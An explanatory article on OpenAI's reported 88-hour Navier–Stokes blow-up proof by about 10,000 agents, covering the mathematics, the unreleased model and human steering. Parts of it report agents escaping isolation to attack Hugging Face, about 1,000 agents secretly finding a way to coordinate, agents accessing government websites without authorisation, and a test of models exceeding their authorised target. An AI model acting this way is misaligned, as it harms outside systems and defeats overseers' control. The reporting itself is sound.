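# OpenAI's 10,000-agent system behind the 88-hour Navier-Stokes proof

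## What OpenAI announced and what the agents proved

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as water and air move. Engineers use them to design aircraft, and forecasters to predict the weather. But for about 90 years nobody knew whether a smooth three-dimensional flow that obeys them could break down, with its speed growing without limit in a finite time. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute put the question on its list of seven Millennium Prize Problems and offered a million dollars for the answer to each.

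On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that a group of about 10,000 AI agents had proved that the breakdown can happen when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid (*On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, 2026). The agents ran on an unreleased model and reached the proof about 88 hours after OpenAI launched the first of them. The written proof, *Finite Time Blowup for Navier–Stokes*, is about 165 pages long. OpenAI released it with a version in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

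### Agents, tokens, Codex and Lean

An agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, so it can carry out a long task in many steps. For example, it might write a short program to test an idea, run it, and use the output to decide what to do next. OpenAI's agents could run code, read a stored copy of the internet, and exchange messages with the other agents in their group.

Language models read and write text in units called tokens, each roughly three quarters of an English word. Companies that sell access to models set separate prices for input tokens, which the model reads, and output tokens, which it writes.

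In this run, OpenAI used Codex, its coding agent, mainly to consolidate the most useful findings from each group of agents. OpenAI then put those findings into new prompts for the groups.

Lean is a proof assistant. Its user writes the definitions, the theorem and the proof in a strict programming language, and a small trusted program called the kernel checks that each step follows. Translating ordinary mathematics into such a language is called formalization. GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's strongest public model at the time, formalized and verified the Navier–Stokes proof in another 17 hours. The result is about 230,000 lines long, according to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026). The kernel's approval establishes only that one particular formal statement follows from the axioms and definitions, as *From Solvers to Research* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) explains. People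 still have to judge whether that statement means the same as the original problem by reading both.

### The equations

For a fluid of constant density the equations are

$$\partial_t u + (u\cdot\nabla)u = -\nabla p + \nu\Delta u + f, \qquad \nabla\cdot u = 0.$$

Here $u$ is the fluid's velocity and $p$ its pressure, both of which vary from place to place and from moment to moment. The first equation is Newton's second law for a small parcel of fluid, with the acceleration on the left and the forces on the right. Term by term:

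- $\partial_t u$ is the rate at which the velocity changes at a fixed point.
- $(u\cdot\nabla)u$ is the further change that a parcel undergoes because it travels to a place where the fluid moves differently. The velocity multiplies itself in this term, and most of the mathematical difficulty comes from that.
- $-\nabla p$ is the push from high pressure towards low pressure.
- $\nu\Delta u$ is friction within the fluid. The number $\nu$ is the viscosity, which is higher for honey than for water. The symbol $\Delta$ compares the velocity at a point with the average velocity just around it, so the term slows a fast parcel and speeds up its slow neighbours.
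- $f$ is a force from outside the fluid, such as gravity or the push of a propeller.

The second equation, $\nabla\cdot u = 0$, makes the fluid incompressible, so as much flows out of any region as flows in. Setting $\nu$ to zero gives the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without friction.

A flow is smooth if its velocity and pressure have derivatives of every order, so it contains no jumps, kinks or infinite values. A flow that starts smooth always stays smooth for at least a short time, but mathematicians did not know whether it must stay smooth forever. If it does not, its speed grows beyond every bound near a finite moment called the blow-up time. Viscosity works against blow-up by evening out differences in velocity, while the nonlinear term can concentrate motion into ever smaller regions. In two dimensions, without an outside force, mathematicians have long known that blow-up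 cannot occur. In three dimensions, they had ruled it out only for sufficiently weak initial motion.

No real fluid moves infinitely fast, so blow-up is a failure of the equations, which treat a fluid as continuous at every scale although it consists of molecules. Freiberger (2026), in *Has AI cracked a $1m maths problem?*, wrote that the result does not affect the settings in which engineers and forecasters use the equations.

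### The four statements of the prize problem

The mathematician Charles Fefferman wrote the official description of the problem in 2000. In the institute's current copy, *Existence and Smoothness of the Navier–Stokes Equation* (Fefferman, 2022), he asks for a proof of any one of four statements.

| Statement | Where the fluid is | Outside force | What it asserts |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | All of three-dimensional space | None | Every smooth start leads to a flow that stays smooth forever |
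| B | Space filled with identical repeating cubes | None | The same as A |
| C | All of three-dimensional space | A smooth force is allowed | For some smooth start and force, no smooth flow lasts forever |
| D | Space filled with identical repeating cubes | A smooth force is allowed | The same as C |

Several conditions keep the problem from being trivial. In A and C, the initial velocity must fall off quickly at great distances, and a solution counts only if its total kinetic energy stays below some fixed bound. The force in C must also fade quickly, both far away and at late times, so a proof of C can't rely on an infinitely strong force.

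The statements in each pair are not exact opposites, and much of the later argument about OpenAI's result comes from this. If a fluid blew up with no force, A would be false and C true, since C permits a force of zero. A blow-up that needs a force proves C but doesn't settle A, because the equations might break down under a suitable force and still behave perfectly without one. Fefferman said he chose the four statements to give solvers "reasonable leeway" while keeping the heart of the problem, and OpenAI's proof uses that leeway.

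### The theorem

The main theorem of OpenAI's paper covers every positive viscosity $\nu$. For each one there is a smooth force $f$, equal to zero outside a bounded region of space and a bounded stretch of time, and a flow that solves the equations smoothly at all times $0 \le t < 1$. The fluid starts at rest, so $u = 0$ at time zero, and the flow satisfies

$$\sup_{0\le t<1}\int |u(x,t)|^2\,dx < \infty, \qquad \limsup_{t\to 1}\,\sup_x |u(x,t)| = \infty.$$

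The first condition keeps the kinetic energy, half of that integral, below a fixed bound up to time 1. The second means that the fluid's maximum speed becomes unbounded as time approaches 1. The number 1 is only a choice of units.

Statement C follows quickly. Suppose some other flow had the same start and the same force but stayed smooth forever, with bounded energy. Two such flows must agree for as long as both are smooth, so this one would match OpenAI's flow up to time 1. Its speed would then also grow without bound, which contradicts its smoothness. For D, it helps that all the motion takes place inside a bounded region, because one can fit the flow into a single cube and repeat it in all the others.

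The flow is a vortex. Near its middle, fluid spirals in towards an axis and escapes along the axis in both directions. Fluid that moves inward carries its angular momentum with it, so it spins faster, though viscosity removes some of that momentum. The core shrinks towards a point. Its radius shrinks slightly faster than its height, so it becomes more and more slender, "like spaghetti" in OpenAI's description.

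The speed can become infinite while the energy stays finite because the core's volume shrinks faster than the square of its speed grows. Under the paper's scaling laws, the core's radius shrinks roughly as the square root of the time left before blow-up, and the speed grows roughly as one over that square root. When the time left has fallen by a factor of 10,000, the core is about 100 times thinner and 100 times faster, and its volume is about a millionth of what it was. Energy is proportional to volume times speed squared, so the core then holds roughly a hundredth of its earlier energy.

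The hard part of the proof is keeping the force smooth. Any flow satisfies the equations if $f$ is defined as whatever is left over when the flow is substituted into them, so it is easy to produce a blow-up with some force. But that force is usually infinite at the moment of blow-up, which the prize problem does not allow. OpenAI's vortex alone has this defect, because the force needed to sustain it grows without bound in a ring around the core. The construction therefore adds rapidly oscillating pulses in that ring. The vortex's motion sustains the pulses, and the momentum they carry cancels the infinite part of the force. Further corrections remove the remaining irregularities, so that the final force is smooth even at the instant of blow-up.

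### Forced and unforced blow-up

Most specialists had been working on a different version of the problem. On the day of the announcement, Scientific American reported that experts typically omit $f$, assuming that any blow-up would be the same with or without it. Two weeks later, in the magazine's article *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?*, the mathematician Luis Silvestre told Howlett that "the most important problem is unsolved," though he accepted that the Clay problem was settled.

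Part of the reason is that being able to choose the force gives mathematicians a great deal of freedom, and *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* reports that they expected the forced version to be much easier. The larger reason is that blow-up without a force would reveal more about fluids, because it would come entirely from the fluid's own motion, whereas blow-up under a force might result entirely from the force's design. Diego Córdoba, who developed the method of forced blow-up with Luis Martínez-Zoroa, defended the forced problem to Howlett, arguing that every known fluid is under some external force.

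Córdoba's point is fair as far as it goes, but the force in OpenAI's proof is very different from gravity. *Regularity of asymptotically axisymmetric solutions to the 3D Navier-Stokes equations* (2026), posted by three mathematicians ten days after the announcement, proves that flows with the main features of OpenAI's vortex cannot blow up if the force is analytic. Analytic is a stricter condition than smooth. An analytic function equals its Taylor series near every point, so its values in one small region determine its values everywhere else. OpenAI's force cannot be analytic, because it is zero outside a bounded region but not everywhere inside it. A constant force such as gravity is analytic, and so is a force of zero. A vortex of this kind will therefore not blow up under gravity, and no refinement of it will prove blowup without a force.

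The strength of the force, however, does not matter. In *A Simplified Proof of Finite-time Blowup of Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing*, Lei and Ren (2026) start from a moment shortly before the blow-up, when the vortex is already spinning, and then rescale the flow to get a blow-up under an arbitrarily weak force. The force must still have the right shape, and the fluid must already be moving in the right way.

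None of this is evidence against unforced blow-up by another route. The day before OpenAI's announcement, Terence Tao wrote in *Finite time blowup with smooth forcing term for the incompressible porous medium* (2026) that experts widely expected blow-up to be possible with a smooth force and even without one. He later reported in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that in November Levent Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster had produced a proof of the unforced case, using AI heavily and starting from a different kind of solution. In the earlier post, from September, Tao also called solving such problems "only a proxy goal" for mathematical understanding, which is a more general reason not to make too much of the answer alone.

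In the same effort, OpenAI's agents proved one blow-up result with no outside force. *Finite Time Blowup for the Euler Equation* establishes it for the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity and are not on the Clay Institute's list.

Fefferman told Quanta Magazine that he was "thrilled that the problem was solved" (*AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*). The Clay Mathematics Institute considers a Navier–Stokes resolution in either direction for the prize, but only once two years have passed since publication and mathematicians have generally accepted the proof. OpenAI says that it does not intend to claim the money, and that it released the result to report on the progress of its models.

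## The unreleased model that powered the agents

OpenAI did not name the model when it announced the Navier–Stokes proof. It called the model "a new internal model" in the announcement and a "next-generation model" in a thread on X the same day (OpenAI, 2026). A month earlier, the company had named an unreleased model. *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, which OpenAI published on 1 August, credited its results to "an internal version of Astra, our next major model", later released as GPT-6 Astra.

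Some people call the Navier–Stokes model "Astra-next". The label appears to come from a headline in the newsletter AINews, which the news aggregator AInauten reproduced in *OpenAI reports Navier-Stokes singularity find in 88 hours using Astra-next*. OpenAI did not use the label in the announcement or the thread. The label also implies that the model is a direct successor to Astra, which OpenAI has not confirmed.

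At the press briefing, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, described the run as a test of a system that the company was training for "general purpose intelligence", according to The Deep View's *A future OpenAI model is already breaking new ground*. OpenAI did not build the model specially for mathematics.

### What "training since 28 August" can mean

OpenAI wrote that it had started training the model on 28 August and was still training it. It launched the first agents on 1 September, so the model had trained for only four or five days when it started on the Millennium Prize Problems.

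The two dates are easy to confuse. Semafor's *OpenAI agents find proof to $1 million Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) gives 28 August as the day OpenAI deployed the agents. But 88 hours from then would put the proof no later than 1 September, the day OpenAI heard the rumours that prompted the effort. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026), like OpenAI, gives 1 September as the day the effort began.

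How surprising those four or five days are depends on what the company counts as training. Developers train a language model in stages. In pretraining, they start with random numbers and adjust them until the model predicts text well, which usually takes weeks or months for a leading model. The resulting base model can continue a piece of text but is poor at carrying out a long task. Developers then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks such as mathematics problems and training reinforces the behavior that led to success. They can run this stage several times on the same base model and save a working copy at any point.

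OpenAI's statement could therefore describe any of these:

- OpenAI began to pretrain an entirely new model on 28 August.
- OpenAI had already pretrained a new base model, and began reinforcement learning on it that day.
- OpenAI began another round of reinforcement learning on the base model that GPT-6 Astra already used.

OpenAI is very unlikely to have trained the model from scratch, though its words, taken literally, suggest that it did. *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, which OpenAI posted on 21 September, opens with "On August 28, we began training a new internal model." By 1 September, OpenAI had already seen what it called a "step change" in the model's performance. To finish in four and a half days, a pretraining run of 10²⁶ operations, the size above which California law classes a model as a frontier model, would need roughly 250,000 chips, each sustaining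 10¹⁵ operations per second, which is about what a leading chip achieves in practice. A company as large as OpenAI might conceivably gather that many chips, but it would have no time left for the reinforcement learning that turns a base model into a capable agent.

OpenAI's other statements from August also point to a later stage of training. OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment while it strengthened its research environments and monitoring. Its largest planned reinforcement-learning run was still on hold, but it was doing smaller-scale training. So OpenAI had models that month that were past pretraining and ready for more reinforcement learning. A run that began on 28 August would be consistent with this, though OpenAI has not linked the internal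 model to either the paused training or the smaller runs.

The evidence therefore favours a new stage of training on an existing model. It does not show whether the base model was Astra's or a newer one. The phrase "next-generation model" and the size of the improvement that OpenAI reported are weak evidence for a newer one, because companies use "generation" loosely and a long round of reinforcement learning can produce a large improvement on its own.

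### The change of version during the run

OpenAI wrote that a further trained version of the model became available during the effort and that it moved the agents to that version. This is another sign of reinforcement learning, during which a developer can save a usable copy every few days or more often.

Replacing the model underneath a running agent is simple in principle, because most of what the agent has worked out is stored as text and files, such as its notes, programs and messages to other agents. A new version of the model can read these and continue the work.

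OpenAI has not given the hour of the change or said how far the proof had got by then. The extra training may have mattered a great deal if the decisive ideas came after the change, but if they came before, the original version might have finished the proof without it. Outsiders can't repeat the run to find out, because they have access to neither version.

### Size, base model and benchmark scores

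The announcement doesn't give the model's size, training compute or context length, or identify its base model. OpenAI wrote that the model had shown "unprecedented performance in our benchmarks, including mathematics", and in the thread it claimed a "step-function improvement on many benchmarks", but it published no scores with either claim.

On some well-known tests, a score for the unreleased model would have revealed little, because the public model had left almost no room for improvement. OpenAI's launch post for the public model, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a collection of very difficult mathematics problems, and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a test of reasoning in unfamiliar settings. But GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which measures how well a model operates a computer, so OpenAI could have used that test to show the difference between the two models.

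The launch post also reports a safety test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task would go beyond the target it was authorised to work on. Without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products, the older GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases and GPT-6 Astra in none. OpenAI has not published a figure for the internal model. One would be useful, because the Navier–Stokes agents spent days on a task that might well have been impossible.

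Without scores, most of the public evidence that the model is "significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra" comes from the mathematics it has produced.

### More than 100 open problems, then 722 manuscripts

On 21 September, 24 days after training began, OpenAI announced that the model had resolved more than 100 other long-standing open problems across most areas of mathematics. It said the pace had surprised its own mathematicians. It did not publish the proofs then because it wanted advice on how to release them.

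The advice came from the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI), a group of nine mathematicians hosted by the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. Its members include Timothy Gowers, Martin Hairer and Edward Witten. According to AGMAI's website, OpenAI had approached some of them about an external advisory board, but they chose to form an independent group instead and are unpaid.

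AGMAI received more than 600 replies when it asked mathematicians how AI companies should release such results. Its recommendations, *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), begin by asking the companies to stop testing advanced problems on private models. *OpenAI maths release* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the group also asked for the prompts, time and computing cost behind each result, and warned of a "two-tier system" in which the companies get ahead of everyone else.

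OpenAI took only part of this advice. On 6 October it published 722 manuscripts, grouped into 372 families of related results, with Lean versions of many of the proofs. It also released ten summaries of the model's reasoning and estimated, in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, that the average result used computing equivalent to about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. But in the same post it defended testing its internal models on mathematics, saying this helps it develop tools for scientists.

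Constantin says the Navier–Stokes model produced the manuscripts, and OpenAI's post links to the Navier–Stokes announcement when it mentions the model. The two efforts otherwise had little in common, since nearly every manuscript came from one prompt to one agent. OpenAI may also have trained the model further between September and October, so the October results don't reliably measure the version that found the Navier–Stokes proof.

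One striking result in the manuscripts is that Kakeya sets in four dimensions have full dimension. A Kakeya set contains a line segment of length one in every direction, and the question is how small such a set can be. Another is a quasi-Riemann hypothesis. The Riemann hypothesis places all the important zeros of a certain function on a single line, whereas the quasi-Riemann hypothesis only confines them to a narrower strip than mathematicians had managed before. OpenAI's model was not alone in reaching results of this importance. According to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, Alpöge announced a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis in November, found with Anthropic's model Claude, and released it in Lean.

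OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems. If each of the 372 families settled exactly one, the success rate would be about 9%. This is a rough estimate, because a family may cover several problems or only part of one. The rate also depends on how hard the chosen problems were and how many of the proofs are correct.

About half of the manuscripts were unverified at release, according to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*. OpenAI warned that some of the results without a Lean version could have problems. Within days it withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised fourteen more. Those seventeen are about 2% of the total, but specialists could not have read hundreds of research papers in a few days, so the true share with errors is probably higher.

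Shurui Liu, who wrote the *Notes*, and his collaborators built a checking system called OSVerify, in which one agent proposes possible errors and another tests whether they are real. OSVerify ran on GPT-6 Astra, a weaker model than OpenAI's internal one, but found mistakes in 11 of OpenAI's preprints that the internal model had overlooked in its own work. Liu has an interest in his own tool, and a mistake in a proof doesn't always make the theorem false. The manuscripts are good evidence that the internal model can solve many research problems, but much weaker evidence that any particular unverified proof is right.

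### Whether a public model descends from it

In its October post, OpenAI wrote that it was "working to responsibly release the model that produced these results." Two later versions of Astra could be that model, but there is no proof that either is.

OpenAI delayed the first, GPT-6.1 Astra, on 28 September. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, quoted Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". It had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that ability against the risk of unauthorised behaviour. Persistence would help an agent work on one proof for days, but it is a common aim of training, so it is only weak evidence that Astra powered the agents.

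The second, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out on 17 November. Rojas (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*, names GPT-6 Astra as its predecessor. The new model scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step professional work, at less than a third of the cost. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* calls it "our new frontier model for your hardest projects". Neither source links it to the Navier–Stokes model. OpenAI might have reused some of that model's training data and methods, as developers often do, but this is a guess.

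### The safeguards and the September pause

OpenAI reported that it took the same precautions for the Navier–Stokes run as in every evaluation of its frontier models, including monitoring and isolation, which means running the agents in an environment separated from outside systems. OpenAI listed the stored copy of the internet among the agents' tools, but it is also a safeguard, because an agent that reads a stored page has no contact with the live website.

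OpenAI did not describe the monitoring in detail, but much of it must have been automatic. The agents working on Navier–Stokes sent 2.7 million messages over 88 hours, an average of more than eight a second, which is too many for a team of people to read as they arrived.

OpenAI had recent reasons for caution. In July it had disclosed that agents in its internal cybersecurity tests had reached the internet and attacked the live systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models (Gusev and Bernal Neira, *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, 2026). At the briefing on the Navier–Stokes proof, Pachocki said of OpenAI's systems that "their capabilities are advancing faster than our understanding of them in some sense."

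Less than two weeks after that briefing, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its strongest models. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, says the pause lasted from 20 September to 1 October and came after a research model gained limited internet access. Frontier training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. During the pause, Beaumont reported that it followed OpenAI's disclosure that agents had in some cases exceeded their instructions, including by accessing government websites without authorisation.

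It is not clear whether the research model was the one behind the Navier–Stokes proof. The description would fit that model as well as others, and Beaumont does not identify the model involved.

The pause very probably covered the Navier–Stokes model. It applied to OpenAI's most capable models, and twelve days before it began, OpenAI had described the Navier–Stokes model as still in training and well ahead of its best public one. If so, the more than 100 results that OpenAI announced on 21 September must date from before the pause, within about three weeks of the start of training.

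## How the agents were organised and how people steered them

OpenAI divided its 10,000 agents into groups, gave the groups different problems or different versions of a problem, and let each agent exchange messages with the others in its group. The agents in each group seem to have organised their own work. OpenAI's staff chose the targets, moved agents between them and carried findings from one group to another.

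### The launch on 1 September

On Tuesday 1 September, after hearing a rumour that two Millennium Prize Problems had been solved, OpenAI launched agents on all the open ones and on a few other important problems. Six of the seven were officially open at the time: Navier–Stokes, the Riemann hypothesis, P versus NP, the Hodge conjecture, the Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture, and the Yang–Mills mass gap.

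OpenAI acted within hours. The first agents started about 88 hours before the proof came on Saturday 5 September, which puts their start between Tuesday morning and early Wednesday. OpenAI could not have built software for thousands of communicating agents within hours, so it must already have had most of the system.

For each problem, OpenAI wrote several versions of the problem statement and gave them to different groups. Some of the Navier–Stokes groups received statements A and B, which assert that a fluid with no outside force always stays smooth. Others received C and D, which assert that a fluid can break down when a smooth force is allowed.

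OpenAI did not explain why it kept the two pairs apart, but there are good reasons to do so. Proving A requires an argument that covers every possible flow, while proving C requires constructing only one flow that breaks down, so the two tasks need different methods. Agents who could all message each other might also have settled on whichever side looked better in the first few hours and abandoned the other.

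The proof uses a nonzero force. Version C explicitly permits this, so nobody at OpenAI had to suggest it to a group working on C. But C also permits a force of zero, the case most specialists had studied, so a person or an agent had to decide to use a nonzero one. OpenAI has not said whether that decision first appeared in a prompt or in the agents' work.

### How agents in a group worked together

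Noam Brown, who helped create OpenAI's first reasoning models and now works on multi-agent systems, has given the fullest description of how such agents communicate. He gave it in an interview published nine days after the announcement (Patel, 2026, *Noam Brown*). Brown was talking about OpenAI's multi-agent systems in general and did not go through the records of this run. But the interview began with the Navier–Stokes result, so his description very probably applies to this run.

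Many developers have one agent act as a coordinator, which divides the task, hands the parts to sub-agents and collects their answers. In the Chinese translation that 程 (2026) published as *OpenAI推理之父最新访谈！数学只是多智能体时代的开胃菜*, Brown calls this arrangement reasonable and useful but points out two weaknesses. Sub-agents with similar tasks usually can't communicate with each other, so one may work on a question that another has already answered. A sub-agent that doesn't understand its task can only send it back with a question or guess what it means. Developers can fix either problem by adding a communication channel, but this makes the framework much more complicated.

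Brown and his colleagues went to the other extreme and built in as little structure as they could. They gave each agent a simple tool for sending a message to another agent, and let the agents find good ways to use it. An agent can send a message at any moment with a single call to the tool. The system then adds the message to the recipient's context, which is the text a model uses to produce its next words. The recipient reads the message along with its own notes and can reply the same way.

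Brown compared the result to people working on Slack, the office chat program. He recalled one agent announcing an answer and another replying that it had found a different one. The two asked each other how they had got their answers and found where their reasoning differed. One then told the rest of the agents that it had changed its answer because the other was right.

Brown also acknowledged a drawback of this design. An agent working alone has everything it has done in its context, but each agent in a group has only its own work and the messages it has received. Brown therefore called a group less efficient than one agent thinking for longer. The group's advantage is speed, since nobody wants to wait three years for one agent to finish.

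OpenAI also trains its models to work together. *88小时抵一个人思考4000年！OpenAI核心研究员*, 许's summary and transcript of the same interview, reports that Brown raised this when he explained the attack on Hugging Face. About 1,000 agents that OpenAI was evaluating separately had found an unexpected way to communicate and begun to coordinate. Brown suspected that they had learned to do this in training, where any other agent they met was a highly cooperative partner.

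He still defended that kind of training. He argued that the alternative is to train agents as rivals that deceive each other, whereas a thousand cooperative agents pose roughly one alignment problem instead of a thousand. He added that people at OpenAI disagree about this.

The Navier–Stokes agents therefore probably needed little instruction in how to collaborate. The Hugging Face case also shows that agents may not stay separate even when a test is designed to keep them apart. There is no evidence that agents in the Navier–Stokes run found a way to message other groups, but OpenAI has published no logs that would show whether they did.

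Leaving agents to organise themselves is fairly new in practice. In *The Dot and the Swarm*, Mollick (2026) writes that he now thinks organising work is another thing AI can learn to do. He teaches managers and researches management, and he admits he was wrong to expect that people would have to design teams of agents carefully, much as they build a company.

Anthropic compared the two approaches on a different task, finding security flaws in software. In one arrangement, its researchers assigned each agent a place to search in advance, and the agents worked independently. In the other, the agents could coordinate. Without being assigned roles, the coordinating agents built their own tools, specialised in particular kinds of flaw, and concentrated on where flaws seemed easiest to find.

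However, in the core parts of the code, the two arrangements used a similar number of tokens for each flaw, so the coordinating agents were not clearly more efficient. The two arrangements mostly found different flaws, with only 12 in common. Searching for flaws is also more forgiving than proving a theorem, because an overlooked flaw does no harm to the other agents' work, while a false lemma can ruin every later step that depends on it. Anthropic's experiment is good evidence that agents can divide up work without a plan from people, but weaker evidence that they can do it well on a long proof.

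### The Euler result and the move to Navier–Stokes

OpenAI also gave its agents some problems that it called "easier" (its quotation marks). One was whether solutions to the Euler equations can blow up. Nearly 100 agents worked on it together for about 50 hours and proved that they can, with no outside force. OpenAI wrote that the agents had surprised its staff.

The 50-hour Euler run must have taken place during the 88 hours reported for the Navier–Stokes proof. Quanta Magazine described the Euler run, then the larger group that OpenAI deployed on Navier–Stokes, then a proof "after 88 hours", which could be read to mean that the 88 hours began when the Euler run ended. The two periods would then total 138 hours, but the five days from Tuesday to Saturday contain only 120.

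Even if the Euler agents were among the first that OpenAI launched, they finished no earlier than Thursday 3 September, leaving at most about 38 hours. Some groups had been working on Navier–Stokes from the beginning, but the concentrated effort on it lasted less than half of the 88 hours.

After the Euler proof, OpenAI's staff judged Navier–Stokes the most promising of the remaining problems. Blow-up in the Euler equations had already shown that a fluid without friction can concentrate its own motion without limit. For Navier–Stokes, the agents still had the hard task of showing that this concentration can happen faster than viscosity spreads the motion out.

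The staff then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and put the Euler proof into those agents' prompts. Moving an agent mostly means reallocating computing power, because the same model runs every agent and can work on any problem given a new prompt. OpenAI has not said whether the agents kept their earlier notes or started afresh. At some point in the run, the staff also switched the agents to a further trained version of the model.

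It is unclear how much the Euler proof helped. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* reports that the OpenAI mathematician Sébastien Bubeck said at the press briefing that the model had solved Euler by totally different means from those of Buckmaster and Alpöge, who had proved blow-up with a smooth force. The article adds that OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof followed a method similar to Buckmaster and Alpöge's. If both descriptions are right, the agents can't simply have added viscosity to their Euler proof. They may have borrowed parts of it, or gained little more than confidence that they should try to prove blow-up. Specialists could learn more by comparing the two papers, though a finished paper often doesn't show how the proof was found.

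### How findings passed between groups

OpenAI encouraged the groups to try a variety of approaches and shared findings between them only "after some time". When groups share everything from the start, they tend to follow the first promising idea and can then all fail for the same reason. But without any sharing, they may repeat each other's mistakes or lack a step that another group already has.

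OpenAI used Codex to consolidate the most useful insights from each group, and staff then used them to write follow-up prompts for the groups. OpenAI wrote that the prompts drew on the agents' own intermediate results, and that the group that found the proof was one of those it guided this way.

Metz reported in *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes Millennium Problem in 88 hours* that OpenAI researchers had passed key ideas between the teams. "Our role was like a bumble bee cross-pollinating across different groups," Dan Roberts, one of the researchers, told Metz.

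The comparison fits in that a bee carries pollen it did not make. But a bee doesn't choose which pollen to carry, and choosing well among hundreds of half-finished ideas is a real part of mathematical research. Suppose one group had found the shrinking vortex and another had worked out the pulses that cancel the infinite part of the force. A prompt that described both would have contained much of the plan of the proof, even if no person had contributed any of the mathematics.

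That example is invented, because OpenAI has not said which findings it passed on, how often it did so, or whether Codex or the staff decided which insights were most useful. The staff's contribution was mostly clerical if they simply forwarded what Codex wrote, but much larger if mathematicians read the summaries and picked out the best ideas.

### How autonomous the run was

An AI system is autonomous in a task to the extent that it, rather than people, makes the decisions the task requires. It can be autonomous in some decisions and not in others, so it helps to consider each one separately.

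| Decision | Who made it |
|---|---|
| Which problems to attempt | OpenAI's staff |
| Which version of a problem each group received | OpenAI's staff |
| Which approaches to try | Apparently the agents, after the staff asked for variety |
| To concentrate on Navier–Stokes after the Euler proof | OpenAI's staff |
| To give the agents the Euler proof | OpenAI's staff, though agents had written the proof |
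| When to change to the newer version of the model | OpenAI's staff |
| Which findings to pass between groups | Codex and the staff, in unknown shares |
| How to divide the work within a group | Apparently the agents |
| The ideas and calculations in the proof | Apparently the agents, who could also read published work |
| When the written proof was complete | Not disclosed |

The staff acted much like the director of a research institute, who picks the problems, assigns people to them and tells one team what another has found. The agents did the teams' work. OpenAI's accounts do not mention anyone supplying a proof idea, a lemma or a calculation, and Bubeck told reporters that the company had not used Buckmaster and Alpöge's prompts or proofs to prompt its models.

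The evidence about how people steered the agents comes almost entirely from OpenAI, so this account is tentative. A request for varied approaches could be as vague as "try something different" or as specific as the name of a published method. Only a specific request would give the agents a mathematical idea, and nobody can tell which kind it was without seeing the prompts.

Some of the steering was necessary only because of how OpenAI had built the system. One group of agents found the Euler proof, but messages did not pass between groups, so a person had to bring it to the agents working on Navier–Stokes. OpenAI could probably automate that step by letting groups post results where all the others can read them. The decision to abandon five famous problems for a sixth, by contrast, required a judgement about which problem was within reach, and it determined where most of the later effort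 went.

Press accounts used the word "autonomous" in different ways. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize* described agents that worked "largely autonomously" for 88 hours. That fairly describes the mathematics within a group of agents but omits the changes of direction during the run. Quanta Magazine's description, "autonomous AI agents under their [OpenAI's mathematicians'] direction", is more accurate because the agents chose their own steps toward targets that the mathematicians set.

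A much stronger version circulated on the morning of the announcement. Citing a statement by Buckmaster, Scientific American's *AI may have just solved a million-dollar math problem* reported that OpenAI's researchers had used the model to finish the job "with a single prompt". If so, the agents would have made nearly every decision after the problem was chosen.

Buckmaster says that on a call on Sunday 6 September, OpenAI showed him a prompt and told him it had given the model only the problem statement. But during the call, members of OpenAI's team sent in corrections. He learned that a whole team had worked on the problem and tried several things, that the team had first given the model easier problems, including Euler, and that it had used Codex to write the prompt he had seen. He concluded that the claim of very little human input was untrue.

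OpenAI's announcement two days later agrees with the corrected version on the easier problems, the variety of attempts and the use of Codex. It also states that the successful group received follow-up prompts, which rules out a single prompt. Buckmaster says he learned that the work had started on the unforced problem, but OpenAI wrote that its groups covered all four statements. Both could be true if the staff began with A and B and added C and D soon afterwards, but OpenAI has not said when each group started.

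None of this shows that the steering was necessary. To find out, OpenAI would have to repeat the run without the Euler proof, or without passing findings between groups, and it has published no such test. Nearly all the manuscripts it released in October came from one prompt to one agent. They show that the model can do a great deal without steering, though the problems were probably easier on average.

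### Roles, memory and the groups that failed

OpenAI has not said whether it gave the agents different roles. *OpenAI 攻克千禧难题？*, an article on the Chinese technology site 雷峰网, lists five: searching for the shape of the vortex, trying ranges of parameters, checking the direction of the stresses, looking for lemmas, and investigating why a route had failed. The article gives no source for these roles, and they match nothing OpenAI has published, so the list is best read as a guess.

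The mathematics behind the guess is sound, though. The parts of the construction depend on each other. The pulses can cancel only forces that point in certain directions, so a vortex may blow up as intended but leave behind a force they cannot cancel. Changing the flow to correct this can upset the conditions that join the vortex to the calmer fluid outside it. An agent working on one part had to know what the others required, and a group needed a way to keep the parts consistent. It could have given agents specialised roles or had many agents each attempt the whole construction.

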